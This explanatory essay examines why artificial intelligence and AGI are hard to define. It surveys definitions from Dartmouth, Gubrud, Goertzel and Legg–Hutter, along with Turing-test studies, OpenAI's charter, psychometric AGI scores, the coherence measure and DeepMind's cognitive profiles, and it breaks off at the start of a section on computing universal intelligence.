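# Defining artificial intelligence: why it is hard, and whether research needs a definition

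## What "intelligence", "AI" and "AGI" are used to mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make machines do things that seem to need intelligence when people do them, such as playing chess, translating a letter or proving a theorem. The term refers both to this field of research and to the machines it produces, as when someone says that an AI wrote an email. A researcher can work in the field while doubting that any machine so far should be called intelligent.

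The term "artificial intelligence" comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, dated August 31, 1955. In it, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten people at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire the following summer. They based the study on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They listed things they hoped to get machines to do, including using language, forming abstractions and improving themselves, but did not define intelligence. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these goals in a summer, and that the main obstacle was that people did not yet know how to write programs that made full use of existing computers.

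McCarthy also had a practical reason for wanting a new name. At MIT, the mathematician Norbert Wiener had already established cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to *Why Rebranding AI as “Superintelligence” is Dumb* (Tewari, 2026), McCarthy cared more about reasoning and logical deduction than about the analog feedback that cybernetics emphasized, and he wanted a name that kept the two apart. Separating them did not require anyone to settle what intelligence is. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump directed US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Researchers usually use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain.

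### How "AGI" came into use

The Dartmouth group had hoped for machines with something like the full range of human ability. Pei Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, describes how most of the field gave up that aim during the 1970s and 1980s, partly because it had proved difficult, and turned to programs for particular problems. Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, is one of the minority who kept the older goal. He writes that for many of them, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is simply the original "AI", renamed to distinguish it from the other work that had come to be called AI.

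The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), where Mark Gubrud worried that new technologies, including AGI, would set off an arms race. He used the term for systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. He added that such systems need not be "conscious". He cared about whether they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle.

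Gubrud's use of the phrase did not spread, and the people who made it popular learned of his paper only years afterwards. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad, human-level abilities and could not find a title. "Real AI" seemed too provocative. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel accepted it without much enthusiasm. He liked the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure, but he thought each of the three words was flawed. He objected to "intelligence" because nobody has a fully clear idea what it means.

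The opening chapter of that book, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, contrasted AGI with "narrow AI", meaning programs that do one specialized thing, such as diagnose diseases or play chess. An AGI would solve a variety of complex problems in different domains and control itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". Taken literally, this requires an AGI to have feelings, whereas Gubrud's definition would include a system that could run a factory but felt nothing.

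The word "general" is also ambiguous. Wang knows of no AGI researcher who has aimed at a machine that can solve every problem, though critics sometimes attack the field as if that were the goal. A common and much weaker reading is that an AGI can solve any problem humans can solve. Wang and Goertzel once described generality as the potential to learn to solve any problem in any domain, given suitable experience. Humans are an awkward standard for generality because they are not very general themselves. Pennachin and Goertzel point out that most people are poor at estimating probabilities in the abstract and do much better when the same task is presented as a familiar social situation.

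Breadth is also different from level of ability. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. In everyday talk about AGI, people now tend to merge the two. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who say "AGI" mean superintelligence, while others mean something else, such as machine consciousness.

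### What a large language model is

Most current argument about AGI concerns large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and its competitors. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers so that the word that did come next would have received a slightly higher probability. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the network predicts text well. It can then write by repeatedly choosing a likely next word and adding it to the text.

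A network trained only in this way continues documents, which is not quite what people want from an assistant. So developers train it further, typically on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its replies, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. The resulting model follows instructions and works through problems.

The phrase "only predicts the next word" describes a language model's early training task. Doing that task well may require a good deal, so the phrase doesn't show that the model can do little. To predict how a sentence about boiling water on a mountain will end, a network needs some information about water, or at least about what people write about water. Agüera y Arcas argues on these grounds that next-word prediction is special because it forces a system to acquire knowledge of the world along with grammar. His claim is about what the networks can do, not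 whether they understand any of it. AGI is a goal that researchers have pursued with logic-based systems, models of human cognition and several other designs, so the term is not a synonym for "language model", although Wang finds that many people now use the two interchangeably.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

People arguing about whether a machine is "really" intelligent may have any of four questions in mind.

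One question is how capable the system is, meaning which tasks it can do, how reliably, and with how much help. Testing can answer this in principle, but designing a fair test is harder than it looks.

"Intelligence" can also mean understanding. A system that gives the right answer may grasp what the words mean, or it may only handle them according to their form. Philosophers disagree about whether any amount of correct behaviour could show which it is doing.

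Experience is also a separate property. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like to taste coffee or have a headache. Most people think dogs have experiences, even though dogs can't do algebra.

The last question, computability, is whether a computer with the right program and as much time and memory as it needed could do everything a human mind does. The Dartmouth conjecture amounts to an early and confident claim that it could. Because the question isn't about any particular machine, someone can accept the conjecture and still think that every existing system falls far short, or be deeply impressed by existing systems and still think that the human mind has some power no program will ever match.

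Answering one of these does not answer the others without further argument, and the field's vocabulary has made it easy to skip the argument. For example, according to Goertzel, the inventor Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" to mean roughly what Goertzel called AGI, which is a matter of capability. The philosopher John Searle had used the phrase for the thesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really does have one. Two people who agree that strong AI is possible could therefore mean different things.

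### Some seventy definitions of intelligence

People disagreed about what "intelligence" means long before there were computers. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some 70 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Four of them show the range. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. Howard Gardner, also a psychologist, defines it as the ability to solve problems or create products that some culture values. Minsky, one of the Dartmouth four, calls it "the ability to solve hard problems". Roger Schank, another AI researcher, writes that "Intelligence means getting better over time."

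These four definitions differ in what they count as intelligent. Take a chess program that beats every human player but never improves. It is intelligent by Minsky's definition, at least about chess, but not by Schank's. A newborn baby is intelligent by Schank's definition but not by Minsky's. By Gardner's, the program's skill counts because some cultures value chess, so the same program could stop being intelligent if they stopped valuing the game. Boring's definition can't be applied until someone chooses a test.

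Legg and Hutter were nonetheless struck by how much the entries have in common. They identified three shared features: intelligence is a property of an agent dealing with an environment, it has to do with succeeding at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They grant that it is hard to call any one definition objectively correct, and claim only that some are more concise, precise and general than others.

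The common core fits the AI researchers' definitions in the collection better than the psychologists'. By a rough count, ten of the 18 entries from AI researchers mention goals or ends, compared with only about five of the 35 from psychologists. The psychologists more often write about learning, judgement, abstract thought or adjustment to new situations. Legg and Hutter reply that their definition already implies learning and understanding, because an agent needs both to succeed in many environments. This is plausible for learning, but the claim about understanding assumes that anything that succeeds in a wide enough range of environments must understand, which is the point in dispute.

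### What a definition is for, and what makes one good

Definitions vary partly because people use them for different purposes. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang distinguishes a dictionary definition, which describes how people use a word, from a working definition, which a researcher proposes and adopts to guide research. Wang thinks AI has a fairly clear dictionary definition, which is whatever AI researchers have been doing. That is enough for a journal editor deciding whether a submission is within the journal's scope. But he says a team that adopted it as a research goal would end in chaos, because AI researchers have been doing so many incompatible things.

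A third use of definitions is to decide whether a particular case counts. This requires an operational definition, a procedure for finding out whether the term applies. Boring's is an extreme example, and Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by its conversation is the most famous one. Such a procedure is needed when someone announces that a threshold has been crossed. The chief executive of Nvidia and the president of OpenAI both did so for AGI in September 2026, but the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither specified a definition or a test.

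Wang judges working definitions by four criteria borrowed from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set them out in 1950 while trying to say what probability is. Carnap called the task explication, which he described as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The old concept is the explicandum and its replacement the explicatum. Carnap held that one can ask whether an explication is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than a rival, but that it makes little sense to ask whether it is true, because the old concept is vague.

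His example was the word "fish". Chen (2026) explains in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that in older usage it covered more or less anything that lived in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes mammals. They departed from common usage because the new grouping was more useful for stating what they had discovered about animals.

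Wang's first criterion for a definition of intelligence is similarity to common usage. A definition that did not apply to ordinary humans would describe something else. One that only humans could meet would make AI impossible by definition, and one so broad that it included a list-sorting program would exclude too little to be useful. Within those limits, a definition may ignore some common uses of the word, such as when advertisers call a washing machine "intelligent".

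The second is exactness, which means that the definition should draw a sharp boundary or, if intelligence comes in degrees, give some guidance on how to determine the degree. Wang therefore objects to explaining intelligence in terms of "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness", which are no clearer. The word "hard" in Minsky's definition is similarly unclear, because what is hard depends on who or what is doing the task. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers is hard for a person but easy for a calculator, while recognizing a face was for decades easy for people but hard for machines. Mathematics helps only up to a point, because somebody still has to say what the symbols stand for. For example, people still disagree about how to apply the axioms of probability, even though the axioms themselves are exact.

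Wang takes the criterion of fruitfulness from Carnap but changes it a little. For Carnap, a fruitful concept helps scientists state general laws. Wang wants to build AI, so he looks for a definition that sets a clear goal and specifies which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to leave out. Chen points out that, on either version, nobody can be sure how fruitful a definition is until researchers have worked with it for some time.

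Simplicity is the last criterion, and Carnap considered it the least important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* treats it as a way of choosing among explications that do equally well on the other three criteria. Wang includes it because a simpler concept is easier to use.

The criteria conflict with one another. Once someone has picked a test, Boring's definition is exact and simple, but the only guidance it gives someone building a system is to raise the score. A fuller account of human mental life would be closer to what people mean by "intelligence" but much less exact. Wang accepts that choosing a definition involves compromise, and that researchers weigh the criteria differently even when they agree on all four. Researchers can therefore use the criteria to reject a bad definition, but not to identify a single best one.

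Definitions of intelligence may also differ because they define different concepts. According to Chen, Carnap came to this conclusion about probability. Theorists had been attacking one another's definitions for years, but many of them were not defining the same thing. Some meant the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, others meant how often something happens in the long run, and no broader concept covered both. Minsky's definition of intelligence concerns what a system can do now, while Schank's concerns how it changes. If these are separate concepts that share a word, making either definition more exact will not reconcile them.

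## Definitions that test performance: conversation, paid work and human cognitive tests

Alan Turing opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" He wrote that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which he found absurd. So he replaced the question with one that an experiment could answer.

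### The imitation game

The experiment is based on a party game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is the woman. The woman tries to help and the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In most later versions, the interrogator has to tell a person from a machine. Writing hides the machine's voice and body, and the interrogator may raise any subject. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questioning, would have no more than a 70% chance of picking correctly.

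In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a controlled Turing test with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each round, a participant held two five-minute text conversations at the same time, one with another participant and one with a machine, and then said which was the human. One machine was ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules to turn a person's statements into questions. The other three were large language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B.

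Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so they did worse than chance at identifying the real person. They picked LLaMa 56% of the time, ELIZA 23% and GPT-4o 21%. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had been instructed to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without this character, the rates fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa. With it, LLaMa fooled the online workers 65% of the time but the students only 45%. The study later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*.

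The criterion for passing depends on the test's design. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which each participant talked to a single partner and judged whether it was human. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real humans 67%. GPT-4 did much better than Turing predicted for the year 2000, but worse than the real humans. The later design is harder to dispute, because participants compare the machine directly with a person.

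GPT-4.5 can evidently pass for a person in a short chat, but this is weaker evidence of general ability than it sounds. ELIZA, which has a handful of rules and no knowledge, did about as well as GPT-4o. Adding a paragraph about slang to GPT-4.5's prompt doubled its success rate without making it more intelligent. Jones and Bergen (2024) found that participants relied more on style and on social and emotional cues than on anything traditionally associated with intelligence.

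A capable machine can also lose the game. One that multiplies large numbers instantly has to hide this ability to pass as human. Turing anticipated this in his sample dialogue, where the machine pauses for about thirty seconds over a sum and then gets it wrong. He granted that a machine might lose because it thought in a way very unlike a person's, and he called this a strong objection. But he thought nobody need worry about it if a machine could be built that won. For Turing, winning was enough for intelligence but not necessary. John Searle later denied that winning was enough for understanding.

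### Outperforming people at paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like Gubrud's 1997 definition, this one concerns whether machines could replace people in their jobs, not whether they seem human.

To apply the charter's definition, someone has to list the economically valuable work, compare machines with people on each item and count the items on which machines do better. The definition doesn't specify how to do any of this. "Most" could refer to tasks, jobs, hours or wages, and the choice matters because a system might do four fifths of the tasks in every office job and still be unable to do any of those jobs alone. Building, nursing and cleaning are all economically valuable, so a literal reading requires capable robots. Excluding physical work would limit the definition to desk work, which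 is not what the charter's wording suggests.

The list also changes as machines improve. In the early twentieth century, employers paid rooms full of people to do arithmetic. Machines now do all of that work, so it is no longer on the list of jobs people do. If the list is continually updated to include only work that employers still pay people to do, machines might never be able to do "most" of it, however much work they take over.

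OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests part of the charter's definition. According to a University of Sydney guide (2026), its tasks come from actual work products, such as project documents and data analyses, whereas older benchmarks resemble academic exams. GDPval is a sensible way to test whether a model can produce a good report given the brief and the files. It does not test the charter's other requirement, high autonomy, because in a real job nobody writes out each task in advance, and part of the work is noticing what needs doing.

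### Levels of AGI

The charter sets a single threshold. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead proposed a scale, called Levels of AGI. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), the scale treats intelligence as a matter of degree with more than one dimension, and requires a system to be both highly capable and highly general.

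The first dimension, performance, has five levels above "No AI". An "Emerging" system matches or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. The second dimension, generality, separates systems for one clearly defined kind of task from systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

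AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, counted as Superhuman but narrow, while the 2023 version of ChatGPT counted as general but only Emerging. The scale distinguishes a pocket calculator from an early language model, and it lets people describe how far a system has come without agreeing on a threshold. But it doesn't specify which tasks make up the wide range expected of a general system, or how to test them. Two people could agree on every definition and still place the same model at different levels because one tested it on essays and the other on spatial puzzles.

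### Ten domains from human intelligence tests

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill in using them. They measure it with tasks adapted from human test batteries, which draw on over a century of psychologists' work on which tasks belong in a test of general ability.

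Their list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the three psychologists who developed it. Researchers gave many different tests to large numbers of people and used a statistical method called factor analysis to find scores that rose and fell together. People who do well on one vocabulary test, for example, tend to do well on another, which suggests that both draw on a shared ability. Decades of this research produced a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow this structure.

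Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the broad abilities in CHC that concern smell, touch and physical movement, because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs. They use ten domains, each worth 10% of the total. Several correspond closely to CHC's own categories. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), for example, matches on-the-spot reasoning to what psychologists call fluid reasoning.

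| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle lands on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
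| Long-term memory storage | Summarize a story heard the day before | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the same shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal; copy text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (%)** | | **27** | **57** |

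Points within a domain are divided among narrower abilities. GPT-5's seven points for reasoning include full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know. It lost two of the four points for induction and the single point for adaptation. The standard test of adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by an unstated rule, hears only "right" or "wrong" after each card, and has to notice when the rule changes. In memory retrieval, both models produced ideas fluently but got none of the four points for avoiding made-up facts. One question that tests for this is about Napoleon's main strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place.

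Hendrycks and colleagues consider GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage its most important score. A tester might ask the model about a film it "watched" last weekend, or check whether it still applies a correction that a user made on Monday. GPT-5 could use the information it was given in the current session, but it did not retain new experience afterwards. The researchers compare this to amnesia.

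Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so testers can use the best material available at the time, and a company can't earn a high score just by training on a known list. But people have to grade the systems by hand and may disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and expect different people to publish their own estimates. They also concede that their examples are specific to English, that other weightings would be reasonable, and that full marks would take mastery of every domain, which is much more than a college degree requires.

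They keep their measure separate from economic ones, pointing out that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can be worth billions. That is a good argument against defining AGI by the money it earns, but it doesn't apply to the charter's definition, since an iPhone does not outperform people at most kinds of work. More importantly, they don't offer their score as a predictor of automation. A system could reach 100% without a tax lawyer's specialized knowledge, and one that scored zero on rhythm could still replace many tax lawyers.

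On the project's website, Hendrycks and colleagues list scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still relies on the published scores. The 57% is therefore the score of a model from 2025, not an estimate of what the best systems can do at the end of 2026.

### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

Adding up ten scores implies that a point in one domain is worth the same as a point in another. Fourati (2025) disputes this in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. He argues that abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, and that the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. On this view, a general intelligence needs to be adequate in every domain, so great skill at mathematics can't make up for having no memory.

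His measure replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages. Let $s_i$ be a system's score on domain $i$, as a fraction of full marks, and let $n$ be the number of domains. For any number $p$ other than zero,

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

In words: raise each score to the power $p$, take the average, then undo the power. When $p=1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores pull the result down more and more. At $p=0$ the formula has a limit, the geometric mean, which comes from multiplying the $n$ scores together and taking the $n$th root. At $p=-1$ it gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. Fourati does not choose a single value of $p$. He averages the results over the whole range from $-1$ to $1$:

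$$\mathrm{AGI}_{\mathrm{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1}\mathrm{AGI}_p\,dp.$$

"AUC" stands for "area under the curve". He replaces any score of zero with one millionth, because some of these averages can't be calculated with a zero.

Suppose two systems take tests in four domains. The first scores 60% on each, and the second scores 80%, 80%, 79% and 1%. Both have an ordinary average of 60%, which does not show that the second system fails almost completely in one domain. Every other average of the first system's scores is also 60%, so its final score is 60%. For the second, the geometric mean is the fourth root of 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.79 × 0.01, which is about 27%, and the harmonic mean is about 4%. Its final score, taken over the whole range of $p$, is about 29%.

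Real models look more like the second system. Fourati calculates 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4 from the domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published. He gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58%, one point above the total in the table. Its geometric mean is 16%, and its harmonic mean rounds to zero.

The stricter measure is also flawed, because it is too sensitive to small differences near zero. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for memory storage instead of 0%, the same formula would give it about 36%, half as much again as its actual score, for an improvement no user would notice. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth can't score more than about 38%. The same limit would apply to a person who scored zero on the visual tests because she was blind. Nobody would say she was at most about 38% of the way to general intelligence, so here the measure is far from what people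 mean by the term.

How testers divide up a domain also affects the score. GPT-5 got 60% for auditory processing because it transcribes speech well and has a decent voice, though it scored nothing for rhythm, musical judgment or telling speech sounds apart. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within the domain, the 60% drops almost to zero. He thinks this suggests that the published domain scores are inflated. It could equally show that the geometric mean is unsuitable for combining scores for transcription and rhythm.

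As a check, Fourati compared his results with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that test reasoning about unfamiliar patterns. Versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18%, much closer to 24% than to 58%. By April 2026, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 85% on the same puzzles. Its coherence score could not have passed 38% if it still lacked long-term memory storage. Solving these puzzles is different from having a balanced set of abilities, and the earlier scores were close by coincidence.

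The argument from interdependence is also weaker for machines than for people. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics with no long-term memory storage, a combination that would be very hard to find in a person, who has to learn the mathematics first. How much a gap limits a machine seems to depend on the job. A lack of long-term memory hardly matters for solving an equation but matters a great deal for running a project over several months.

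Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would be seriously impaired, and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. Fourati doesn't think any single number can fully capture general intelligence. He also applied his formula to 17 public benchmarks, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 67%. He cautions that such a figure does not measure progress toward AGI unless the tasks cover every essential ability, and these 17 leave out lasting memory.

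### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, dispense with the single number. Shane Legg, who suggested the name "AGI" to Goertzel, is one of them. Their framework divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking
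- executive functions, such as planning and suppressing a habitual response

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

Burnell and colleagues' list overlaps with that of Hendrycks and colleagues but differs in ways that affect the outcome. Burnell and colleagues treat attention, metacognition and social cognition as separate faculties. They do not count speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and would measure it separately across all the faculties.

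To evaluate a system, testers first give it a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have trained on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers work out what percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

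Hendrycks and colleagues repeatedly refer to a well-educated adult, but their scores come from comparing a model with a description of what such a person can do. Testing a sample of adults would show how well they actually perform, which may be worse than test designers expect.

Someone still has to decide which profiles count as AGI. Burnell and colleagues say that a system which lags behind humans in any one faculty does not match the generality of human intelligence. One possible profile they describe is a system that outperforms the median person in all ten faculties. Few people are that evenly capable. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the real figure would be higher, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of faculties, it would be only about one in eleven.

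The framework is also more a plan than a finished test. The published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and several faculties still lack good private tests. When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, they launched a contest, with $200,000 in prizes, for tests of the five least-covered faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

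### Whether human tests are valid for machines

Both frameworks depend on the assumption that a test that measures an ability in people will measure the same ability in a machine. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

In one of the oldest memory tests, a person hears a list of digits and repeats it. The score is useful because, among people, those who can hold more digits also tend to do better at other things that need working memory. A language model has the whole list in its input and can copy it, so a perfect score may be no guide to how it would follow a conversation among several voices. GPT-5's results fit this worry. It got full marks for working memory with text, none with sound and one point out of four with images. One would expect a person's scores to be much closer together. The factor analysis behind CHC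 theory shows which abilities go together in humans, but the same abilities need not go together in a machine built in a different way.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply partly by testing narrow abilities one at a time, so that strength in one is less likely to hide weakness in another. They treat good results on any particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient for having an ability. They also advise testers to rephrase questions, or use similar ones, to detect memorized answers. These are good precautions against cheating and narrow coverage, but they don't establish that the ten domains are the right way to divide up a machine's abilities.

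*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the psychometric approach with fixing its domains in advance, so that nobody can declare success after picking the tests a system happened to pass. It also points out two omissions. The definition requires a system to cover many domains but not to cope with unfamiliar conditions, and it doesn't state whether the system must act without prompting or only perform well when prompted.

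Burnell and colleagues are more open about the problem. They expect some aspects of human cognition to be irrelevant to machines, and machines to have abilities that no human has. They name construct validity, task quality and variation in a system's answers from one run to the next as the three main sources of uncertainty in any profile. To address this, they propose testing each faculty with several tasks in different formats, so that the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one task. They also define each faculty by what a system accomplishes, whatever mechanism it uses.

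Burnell and colleagues disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about tools. Many AI products can search the web or keep notes in a file. Hendrycks and colleagues call some uses of these tools "capability contortions", such as using a search engine to cover for a model that can't reliably recall facts. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people use and because outsiders often can't separate the parts. They admit that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent on picking up a calculator, and that a history test taken with web access measures searching and not memory. They leave the decision about tools to the designers of each test, but insist that the human sample must have the same ones. The two groups could therefore disagree about whether an assistant that looks up last week's conversation in its notes has remembered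 it.

A more basic difficulty is that validity belongs to a particular claim based on a test score, not to the test itself. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) takes this view, which has a long tradition in educational measurement. A high score on a set of legal questions may be excellent evidence that a model will do well on more questions of that type. The score is consistent with the model being good at legal reasoning, but equally consistent with it being good only at answering questions about a supplied text. A model with only the narrower ability may fail when a client needs someone to find the current law, and more questions of the original type won't show which ability the model has.

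Reynolds adds that sound studies don't necessarily combine into a sound argument. One study may show that a model reasons well on a benchmark, and another that lawyers who check a product's output catch most of its errors. If the second study used a different product on different cases, the two together don't show that a firm can rely on the first model. He gives a real example of a similar inference that failed. Companies advertised that the way they built their legal research tools kept them free of invented material, but researchers who tested the tools found such material in answers to more than 17% of queries.

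The same caution applies to inferring what an AI can do in the world from its cognitive profile. Burnell and colleagues see good theoretical reasons to expect each faculty to matter, since a system that can't plan will probably struggle with long tasks. But they say that researchers still have to demonstrate these links, and that anyone who plans to use a system for a particular job should test it on that job.

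## Mathematical definitions of intelligence

A test that works for people may measure something different in a machine. Some researchers avoid this problem by defining intelligence in terms that apply equally to a person, a dog or a program.

### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) informally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then turn that definition into a formula. They treat every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the money is the reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always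 to guess one head. An intelligent player would notice if they were biased and change the guess.

An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward added up over every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi.$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
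- $\mu$ is a single environment, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The program runs on a chosen "reference machine", a universal Turing machine, meaning an idealized computer that can run any program.
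- $\Upsilon$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short loop can print it. A trillion random digits have high complexity because almost certainly no program much shorter than the digits can print them. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

The weights have to shrink somehow, because there are infinitely many environments and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will predict 10. The formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also produces those four numbers, but then gives 58. The correct answer on an IQ test is 10, and Legg and Hutter's weighting likewise rewards agents that favour simple explanations.

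*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Complexity is also different from difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that is also very easy, because it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

A toy case with three environments shows how the sum works. The numbers are invented, and real environments would need much longer programs.

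| Environment | Shortest program (bits) | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the same button every time | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Alternate between two buttons | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Win at chess | 12 | 1/4,096 | 1 | 0 |

The chess program scores 1/4,096, or about 0.0002. The simple learner scores 0.9/8 + 0.5/32, or about 0.13, although it can't play chess at all. Legg and Hutter likewise conclude that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has very low universal intelligence, because it excels in one complicated environment and fails in very simple ones. They do not know how well a human would do. Much of the brain is specialized for information from human senses, so they suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

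AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter devised earlier, gets the highest possible score. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

### Why nobody can compute the score

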